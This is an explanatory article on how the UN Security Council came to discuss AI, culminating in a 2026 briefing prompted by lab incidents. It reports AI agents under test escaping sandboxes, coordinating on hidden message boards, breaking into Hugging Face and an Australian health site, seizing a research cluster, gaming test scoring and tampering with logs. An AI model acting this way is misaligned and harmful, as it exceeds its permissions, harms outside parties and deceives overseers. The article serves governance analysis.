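# AI as a Security Threat Before the UN Security Council

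## What the Security Council does and how AI reached its agenda

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. It has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all 193 UN member states. It spends most of its time on wars, sanctions and peacekeeping missions. Since July 2023 its members have also met repeatedly on artificial intelligence (AI), at first mainly to discuss how armies, propagandists and peacekeepers might use it. On 23 September 2026 they held their first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. At that meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the technology a threat that no member could contain alone.

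Governments disagree about whether AI belongs on the Security Council's agenda. Some argue that because the technology crosses borders, it is a matter of collective security, the idea that states should meet a common threat together. Others think it belongs with UN bodies in which every country has a seat, or with the UN's specialised agencies. Still others would leave it to national governments and small groups of states. The dispute is also about the Council itself, whose voting rules explain much of what it has and has not done about AI.

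### Members, votes and the veto

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, elects the other ten by a two-thirds majority for two-year terms, and none can serve two terms in a row. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, the elected seats are divided by region: three for Africa, two each for the Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Western group, and one for Eastern Europe.

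A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. By August 2026 Russia, counting the Soviet years, had blocked 162 resolutions and the United States 95, according to the Council on Foreign Relations; France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so a single permanent member can block a resolution on AI but cannot on its own stop the Council from discussing the subject.

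No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force, once it has found a threat to the peace under Article 39. States have produced most of their texts on technology in the Assembly. They have discussed digital security there since 1998 and agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. In August 2025 the Assembly settled the terms of a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI.

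### How a subject gets in

The Council has no standing agenda item on technology and receives no regular report on it. Whether it discusses the subject depends on which member is interested, a point made throughout *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a long study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. A member usually raises the subject when it holds the presidency, which passes to a different member every month. The president picks a subject for its "signature event" and places it under a broad heading, "Maintenance of international peace and security". It then circulates a concept note, a short paper with background and questions for the members, and invites outside speakers, known as briefers.

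The British note for the first AI meeting shows how much a Council president can shape a topic. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, sent it to the Secretary-General four days before the meeting, and it was published as the UN Security Council's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing on the theme “Artificial intelligence”* (2023). The UK listed the opportunities first: AI could watch ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate and forecast where refugees would go. It then listed risks, including deepfakes and what it called "AI frontier risks", such as cyberattacks and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Its three questions for members were about promoting safe development, the UN's own use of AI in peace operations, and how the Council could monitor the danger of AI making conflicts worse.

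The president's choice of briefers matters too. At the start of that month, the UK expected to bring Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to Security Council Report's forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The briefers were instead Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The table lists the forms a Council meeting can take, then the kinds of text that may follow one, each ordered from least to most formal.

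| Form | How it comes about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | One or more members invite the others, with outside experts and often non-members | Informal; does not count as a meeting of the Council |
| Informal interactive dialogue | Members talk in private with invited guests | Informal; leaves no official record |
| Briefing | Invited speakers inform the members at a formal meeting, and the members respond | Formal, with an official record; need not produce a decision |
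| Open debate | Countries outside the Council also speak at a formal meeting | Formal; the widest airing of views |
| Joint statement by some members | Those members sign it | Commits only the signatories |
| Press statement | All fifteen agree on a text for the media | A common position, short of a formal Council document |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen agree, and the president makes the statement at a formal meeting | An official Council document, without the force of a resolution |
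| Resolution | Nine votes in favour and no veto | A formal decision; can bind every UN member |

Press and presidential statements require consensus, so any of the fifteen members can effectively block one. This helps explain why the Council has discussed technology far more than it has agreed on it. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technological themes from late 2016, when Spain and Senegal convened an Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity, to the end of 2025. Nearly two thirds were informal Arria-formula meetings. Five of the 23 were about AI, three of them formal and two Arria-formula.

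### The meetings of 2023

James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), already contains much of the later argument. Cleverly told the members that AI "knows no borders" and would affect their work through deterrence, disinformation and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI, modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools could move around the world almost without trace.

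The two outside briefers talked more about the systems themselves. Clark worried about misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon, and faults may show up only after release because developers do not understand what they are building. Clark compared them to engineers making engines without a science of combustion. Clark proposed testing as the remedy, because without reliable ways to measure what a system can do, governments could not hold companies to account and the companies would always know more than their regulators.

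Zeng went further and told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Zeng said that existing systems could exploit human weaknesses without understanding life and death, and that nobody had yet given a future superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. Zeng proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI. Nearly three years later, Security Council Report was still recommending a similar body, an informal expert group on technology.

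Council members raised some of these points too. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that some models had shown capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and wanted states to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. China's ambassador focused on misuse by terrorists, and the minister from the United Arab Emirates called for early rules but warned against too many of them. The meeting produced no agreed text, and the UK had not planned for one.

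In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on a narrower subject, how people's use of AI affects public debate. It covered hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, and the invited speakers included Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, and the digital anthropologist Rahaf Harfoush, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence”* (2023). In their concept note, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the hosts invited their colleagues to Conference Room 12 rather than the Council's own chamber, in keeping with the meeting's informal format.

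### The presidential statement of October 2024

Before 2026, the closest the Council came to an agreed text on AI was a statement that does not mention AI. Switzerland held the presidency in October 2024 and chose scientific developments as the topic of a signature event. It was particularly interested in neurotechnology, meaning devices that interact with the nervous system. According to the United Nations (2024) summary of the meeting, speakers also raised artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Switzerland also wanted a presidential statement.

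Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) describes in unusual detail how members cut down such a text. Switzerland circulated a first draft on 4 October. The members met once in person and then negotiated by email under a "silence procedure", in which a draft is accepted unless somebody objects by a deadline. Members broke the silence three times. One member had a paragraph removed that would have invited the Secretary-General to brief the Council every year on scientific advances and to consider them in conflict analysis and mission planning. References to human rights law, humanitarian law and the ethical use of science were also removed at one member's request, leaving only a general mention of international law and the Charter. Another request added an acknowledgement of the General Assembly's work. The account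 does not name the members who made these requests, and diplomats do not usually disclose that information.

The final text of the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) is a page and a half of general language. Its one forward-looking commitment is to take scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate", when they affect international peace and security. But all five permanent members accepted the statement, which makes it harder for any of them to argue that the Council should not deal with science.

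It is also the only text on technology as a subject in its own right that the Council had adopted by March 2026, according to Security Council Report. The Council had therefore adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI before 2026. Its texts on other subjects do mention particular technologies. Terrorists' use of the internet, for example, came up in its counter-terrorism work as early as 2005. In 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity and consulted other members individually. They could not agree on how international law applies to state conduct in cyberspace, and some feared interfering with the General Assembly's work, so Estonia dropped the idea.

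### From December 2024 to September 2025

The United States convened the second formal meeting on AI on 19 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Most of the dangers he listed involved human misuse, such as cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace, and surveillance of journalists and dissidents. The exception was a weapon whose algorithm malfunctions and starts a conflict by accident. Guterres asked for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The British speaker, Kariuki, said in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* that the UK was writing a paper on the uses of AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peace operations department.

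This meeting was a step back from 2023 on the behaviour of AI systems. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the members there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk, according to the United Nations transcript. He expected systems to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, but was confident that they would do people's bidding within guardrails set for them. His reassurance rested partly on his view that the systems of the day could not really reason or plan, which soon stopped being accurate. He asked for free, open-source models and for rules that would not hinder them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, the other outside briefer, asked for public investment and a multilateral research institute. The Council had no obvious means of carrying out either briefer's proposals, and the members again adopted nothing.

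Greece, France and the Republic of Korea organised the next discussion, an Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025. Its stated purpose was to find practical ways for the UN, including the Council, to respond to the many existing initiatives on responsible AI. The three briefers came from the Greek government, the UN's communications department and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The Greek official discussed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and argued that national policies alone would not be enough to address them. According to the United Nations transcript, the institute's researcher suggested that the Council hold an annual session to assess the state of AI. This resembled the annual briefing that members had cut from the Swiss draft six months earlier. Most participants welcomed further Council work on AI, according to Security Council Report's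 *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though one stressed state sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

The Republic of Korea then used its presidency to hold the largest of these meetings, the Council's first open debate on AI, on 24 September 2025. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate, which took place in the week when heads of state gather in New York for the General Assembly, as Mishra reported for UN News in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. The Korean concept note still dealt largely with how AI is used. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the note's questions included how AI could support peace operations and early warning, and what the Council could do about the most immediate risks of misuse.

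Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, broadened the discussion by video link. The United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), records three risks that Bengio raised. AI could concentrate economic and military power in a few hands. Malicious people could use it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. AI systems could also be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people intend. The extreme case is loss of control, in which systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Bengio said that scientists did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, and that Council members should plan for loss of control even if its probability was small. Bengio also said that the problem crossed national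 borders, and made the same point more sharply a year later, in September 2026. Because states may not trust each other to keep international agreements, Bengio asked for technical means of verifying them.

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was concerned instead that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. Choi proposed smaller systems that need less data and work in more languages. This was closer to many governments' own concerns. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Pakistan's defence minister spoke of autonomous munitions in that year's fighting with India. Poland's president wanted the Council to take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. These remarks are all in the UN's summary of the day, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity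 — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and Russia questioned how such a broad theme related to the Council's mandate. The meeting ended without an agreed text.

The Security Council's discussion of AI changed unevenly between 2023 and 2025. Concern about how AI systems themselves behave came up at the first meeting, faded at the second, and returned at the third with a fuller scientific case behind it. Invited scientists did the most to raise it. Governments, with exceptions such as Mozambique, kept returning to weapons, disinformation, peacekeeping and unequal access, which their diplomats already knew how to discuss and for which the UN already had forums.

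### The four-member statement of December 2025

Slovenia made a last attempt to produce a written text as its two-year term ended. On 31 December 2025, it joined three other Council members, Denmark, France and Greece, in issuing the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025). The four states recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and undertook to "remain seized" of AI's implications for it, meaning that they would keep the matter under attention. They insisted that the use of AI comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, and described AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats.

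The signatories took no position on who should govern AI. Allison Pytlak, who analysed the text for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, thinks the omission is useful because it lets interested members follow the security effects of AI without first settling the dispute over jurisdiction. That is a fair reading, but the omission also left a text that asks very little of anyone. It is the lightest kind of output the Council produces, and France was the only permanent member to sign. The UK and the Republic of Korea, which had convened two of the three formal meetings, did not sign. The risks that Pytlak draws from the text arise from irresponsible use, so Bengio's warning about systems that escape control seems to have had little influence on it. Slovenia left the Council the next day. France held the presidency in September 2026 (United Nations, 2026), the month in which the Council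 took up the safety of the systems themselves.

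## The September 2026 briefing and the incidents behind it

France called the meeting of 23 September 2026 because of a run of accidents that summer. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired it and explained the decision five weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the review Le Grand Continent. He cited a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and several intrusions by versions of Anthropic's Claude. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to secure their models better. Another case, at an Australian government website, became public on the day of the meeting.

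These events differed from most of what Council members had heard about AI since 2023. In the two cases that France cited, developers were testing their own systems, and nobody had told the systems to attack anyone. No army, terrorist or propagandist was using them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents worked on set problems inside sealed-off computers, with no internet access and no permission to contact one another. To see what the models were capable of, OpenAI had also removed some of the safeguards that its public products carry, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model responsible for most of what followed was an internal research system that OpenAI did not intend to release.

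The trouble started during training in May, when agents found a way to leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board. Their repairs accidentally wiped it. Testing resumed, and the agents had built a new message board by 8 July.

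Many of the agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that came up on the message board. Agents pooled what they had found, divided up the work and began looking for solutions on outside services. From 10 July they turned to Hugging Face, where over the following days they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test material into a public collection.

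OpenAI could later read much of the agents' written reasoning, and in some of it agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. One agent paused for this reason. Another then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. At least one agent refused to take part, as a commenter pointed out under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post about the incident on the forum LessWrong.

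Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

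The most detailed outside account comes from three investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises the full report, states that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days in its own records.

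The accounts differ on what the agents were after. Barrot wrote that they broke in to steal the answer keys to the exercise they had to solve. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's account helps reconcile the two. Agents began by looking for answers online, and OpenAI considers this kind of cheating a primary cause of the incident. But most soon had the answers, and Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a trick that worked on every problem in the test. They kept going because a published description of the test led them to suspect that the scoring program would also check whether they had solved the problem in the proper way. They spent days trying to get their cheats past this check, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so none of this improved their scores.

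METR's account fits this sequence better than Barrot's. If agents were only looking for the answers, a developer could hide them more carefully. Agents that study how tests are scored are a harder problem, because developers and governments rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe. Two of the four people who briefed the Council asked for international standards based on such tests.

### Claude and the Australian health portal

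According to Stanciuc, Anthropic reported four cases that summer in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot said that several versions of Claude entered one company's infrastructure without permission, created false identities and tried to send out malicious code. These models, too, should have had no internet access. The Anthropic cases drew much less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, but they matter for the argument about the Council because they show that more than one developer had the problem.

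OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been part of an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. In June, one of its agents got into an Australian government website that held statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public material. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters about the breach in New York while the Council was meeting, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government had not learned of the breach until September. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

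The Australian case is the clearest of these examples of a problem between countries. Barrot described Hugging Face as a Franco-American company, and the software that attacked it belonged to an American company, so that dispute was largely between businesses. In Australia, software from a San Francisco company entered a foreign government's system, and that government did not learn of it for about three months. France could not have publicly cited the case when it called the meeting. Barrot later wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident, and the Australian disclosure gives that claim some support.

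### How France set up the meeting

A French diplomatic source first mentioned the meeting to reporters on 14 September, nine days before it took place, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). France scheduled it for the week of world leaders' speeches to the General Assembly, as the Republic of Korea had done in 2025. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Secretary-General had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. The UN's new 40-member Scientific Panel on AI had also just published an account of the Hugging Face attack.

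France argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. That argument concerns how people might misuse AI, whereas the incidents Barrot cited involved AI systems acting without instructions. Both concerns can be valid, but they call for different remedies, and the briefers moved between them.

Barrot, who chaired the briefing, said that AI capabilities should develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency.

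Four people briefed the members. Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke first, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both attended in person. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, joined by video. France had invited the heads of both companies whose systems had caused the incidents, and the head of a company harmed by them.

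China's ambassador spoke for the government, but no one represented the Chinese laboratories whose models compete with the American ones. 尚 and 谭 list only these four as invited speakers and describe all three companies as American. Xinhua, which had good reason to report an invitation to a Chinese firm, mentions none. At the first AI meeting in 2023, by contrast, the UK had paired an Anthropic founder with a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Delangue did mention Chinese technology in 2026, when he described how his company defended itself.

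### What the four briefers told the Council

Bengio gave the harshest account of the summer. He told ambassadors that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other systems, and altered their answers to hide their cheating. According to Stanciuc, he said that a person who did the same things would have committed crimes. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and grouped them, as he had before the Council a year earlier, into catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) quotes him describing the danger as one that "none can contain alone".

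Much of his speech was about the companies that would speak after him. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their explanation that competition left them no choice, telling the members that "the race is not a law of nature." He replied "They can" to the companies' statement that they would slow down if they could.

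Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for the licensing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission for an activity instead of deciding for itself whether it is safe. The timing of the licence would matter, because one required only at release would not have covered the main model involved in the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

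Altman agreed with some of this. He warned that as systems became more autonomous, a small number of people could end up with too much power, or the systems could make decisions that nobody understood or could control. He said that winning a race with other companies did not justify rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). OpenAI's response to the July incident partly supports his claim, since it locked away the model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. However, in the same announcement OpenAI also said it was preparing for its next model, Astra.

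Altman proposed that developers should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI's own research model would have failed this test, because the company found the rising rates of cheating and unauthorised communication in the model's training only when it went back over the records after the attack. Altman also told the Council that accountable governments should shape the most important decisions, which laboratories in San Francisco should not make alone. He asked governments for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which officials, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new weaknesses.

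Amodei called AI the most important global security issue. He said it could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. He expected that it could amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" in another year or two, or less. He saw two main risks, misuse (above all by terrorists who want biological weapons) and models that outgrow their developers' ability to control them. He thought both were serious enough for the Council, not only for economic or technology ministries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*.

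His proposals were the most specific about what states might sign. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. His other proposals were common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way for countries to notify each other of incidents that affect global security. Jack Clark had made testing Anthropic's main request to the Council in 2023. Verification was a newer request for the company, though Bengio had asked the Council for it in 2025.

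Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure that every AI technology it released was safe. Claude's intrusions that summer happened during tests, however, so a company can keep such a promise and still lose control of a model in its own laboratory.

Delangue spoke as the victim, but he was the least alarmed of the four. He told the members that AI had attacked his company but "more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", according to Chronicle.lu. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model with fewer restrictions for the defence, because it found the ordinary restrictions on comparable American tools too tight to work with. The OpenAI agents attacking it were running with some of their safeguards removed. This suggests that stricter safeguards are not always safer, since they can hinder defenders without restraining an attacker whose safeguards have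 been removed.

Delangue thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, with attackers better equipped than defenders and a few companies and countries far ahead of the rest. He warned against stories that make AI sound human or borrow from science fiction, because they frighten the public and are a poor basis for decisions. He wanted wider use of open-source tools and global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He also suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that in July he had asked OpenAI for something similar, along with $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. His company's business is sharing models openly, so he also has a commercial reason to prefer open tools. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief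 UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia by the time of the meeting.

### Where the requests agree and where they conflict

The table sets out the briefers' main concerns and requests.

| | Bengio | Altman | Amodei | Delangue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control | Concentrated power; systems that people cannot understand or control | Biological weapons and other misuse; loss of control | Unequal access to powerful AI |
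| Incidents | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Fast reporting and classification; secure channels for warnings | Notice to other states of incidents that affect global security | Global disclosure standards; compulsory sharing of full agent traces |
| Standards and methods | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Common measures of capability and risk | Common tests; means to verify states' commitments | More open-source tools |
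| Limits on developers | Licences for frontier AI | No building without strong evidence of safety | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; slower development where safety requires it | No keeping of advanced systems entirely behind closed doors |

All four wanted a better way to report incidents, and the summer's events show why. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to work out that its own agents were responsible, and Australia waited months. A shared reporting system might have shortened both delays, though it would not have prevented either intrusion.

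Altman and Delangue disagreed about who should receive the reports. Altman's secure channels would connect governments, infrastructure operators and selected experts, while Delangue wanted anyone to be able to study the full records. Detailed public records of a successful attack could help the next attacker, but confidential ones would leave outsiders relying on what companies and governments choose to tell them. Full traces may also be less reliable than they sound. In the METR investigation, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to noze, so an authority that collected traces would need a way to check them.

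Bengio disagreed with the companies about who can act now. Altman and Amodei both said they were willing to slow down. Before the meeting, both had called for slower development and for talks between the United States and China, while continuing to build more advanced systems, as ABC News pointed out. Bengio thought they did not need to wait for anyone. Altman's own statement supports him, since a company that has slowed down alone before can presumably do it again.

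If OpenAI is right that many other models will soon have the same abilities, a pause by one or two companies would remove the danger only from their own laboratories. Bengio's requests for licensing and international agreements suggest that he accepts this to some extent, since he would have little need of them if he thought the leading companies' restraint was enough. His argument is more useful when read as a claim that competition does not excuse what a company does in the meantime.

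Bengio and the executives also differed on safety methods. Bengio told the Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions, while Amodei pointed out that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes reports on the risks. Both can be true, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability without giving anyone the means to control it. But if Bengio is right, Altman's rule would forbid much of the work that OpenAI and its competitors are doing. Licensing would settle such disputes by letting a public authority decide whether a company may build. According to Xinhua, the two executives asked for common standards and tests, not licensing, and these could leave that decision with the company.

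### The suspicion that the warnings are marketing

Some people saw the companies' warnings as advertising, because a company that announces that its model escaped from a test and hacked another business is also telling customers how powerful the model is. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He said that someone who had committed a serious computer crime would normally have lawyers, not the marketing team, write the press release.

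At the meeting, Bengio himself raised the suspicion, acknowledging that many people thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. He replied that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

The record supports him on the facts. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, so the first public report came from the victim, which had no product to promote by making it. Hugging Face also counted the attackers' actions from its own records. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. METR and Redwood Research reached their own conclusions and, according to noze, took no payment. A head of government announced the Australian case.

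The independent evidence has limits. Three people spent six days examining a week of activity by more than a thousand agents, and OpenAI controlled their access. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions beyond what their report discloses. A commenter on the LessWrong post was still angry about the terms, calling them extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and suggested that the law compel them if they would not volunteer. The objection is reasonable and supports the case for more outside scrutiny, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI invented the attack.

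Hutchins did not claim that it had. He complained about tone and motive, which the technical evidence cannot settle. A company can describe a real accident in a way that flatters its product, and parts of the meeting gave some grounds for that criticism. Amodei, for instance, told the Council about a new enzyme system that Claude had discovered and Anthropic had announced earlier that day. The suspicion is a good reason to rely on METR, Hugging Face and the Australian government before the companies' own descriptions, but not a good reason to dismiss the incidents.

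Hutchins also raised a legal problem that the Council did not resolve. He noted that a hacking offence requires a person to knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The attack harmed the company, but it is unclear who, if anyone, committed an offence. Bengio's remark about actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them points to the same problem.

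### What the meeting produced

The members' responses followed their existing positions. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. The UK called for regulation and more openness from companies, while China asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security.

The meeting was only a briefing, and Xinhua reported proposals from the speakers but no resolution or statement from the Council. All four briefers wanted a reporting system, but they got no commitment to it. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible", which is a large claim for a meeting that bound nobody. Its clearest result was that the heads of the two companies had to discuss their systems' behaviour on the record in front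 of governments, at the same session as a critic and a victim.

The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the Council that week, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which lists it among the developments around the General Assembly.

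## The argument that no state can contain AI risk alone

Bengio told the Council that no single member could contain the threat from AI. Even if he is right, the number of states needed matters. The United States and China reached their deal on incidents that week without the other thirteen members, and a problem that two governments can handle together may not need the Security Council.

Speeches rarely set out an argument step by step. Written out in full, this one has five steps:

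1. AI systems can cause serious harm.
2. The harm can start in one state and land in another.
3. A state's own rules do not bind developers in other states.
4. So each state's safety at home depends partly on what people do abroad.
5. So AI risk is a matter of collective security.

There is more evidence for the claim about serious harm than there was in 2023. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition draws on 100 experts. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, an interview for its launch, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The summer's intrusions came after that interview, but Albanese called the direct effects of the Australian one minor, so the case for serious harm still rests largely on what more capable systems could do.

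The claim about foreign developers is mostly right. A government has some influence over a foreign company because it can keep the company's products out of its market, but it cannot inspect a laboratory abroad or require a licence for training a model there. Market rules also don't cover a model that its developer never sells, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

The last step is the biggest jump, because states depend on one another in many ways that nobody treats as collective security. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for instance, need a common language, and a specialised UN agency sets the rule. The argument therefore needs a further premise about why this kind of dependence is a security matter. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, offered one. According to The News International, he told the Council that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty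 and geopolitical stability fell within its purview, and that it could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences. Read literally, Brown's test would also cover oil and steel. A narrower test would be based on how bad the harm could be and whether states can prevent it separately, which depends on how the harm spreads.

### Four routes across a border

AI risk crosses borders most directly when an AI agent acts over a network. An agent with an internet connection can reach a server in another country as easily as one in the next room, and it needs no accomplice there. In the Australian breach, the agent entered one government's system, but a different government had the most say over how OpenAI tested its models.

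Harm can also spread through a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that once a developer releases a model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Theft would have the same effect without the developer's consent, and the thief might get a model that the company had decided was too dangerous to release.

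Misuse is a separate route because its effects spread even if the AI system stays where it is. Someone might use a model to help design a pathogen, which could then spread without further help from AI. The World Health Organization wrote in 2002 that a country could control drug resistance perfectly at home and still import resistant germs through travel and trade. Bengio makes nearly the same claim about AI. The economist Scott Barrett quotes the WHO's statement in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Barrett also recalls that China kept its outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret, and that the disease spread around the world within weeks. The international rules then in force required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. The briefers who asked the Council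 for incident reporting wanted to close a similar gap.

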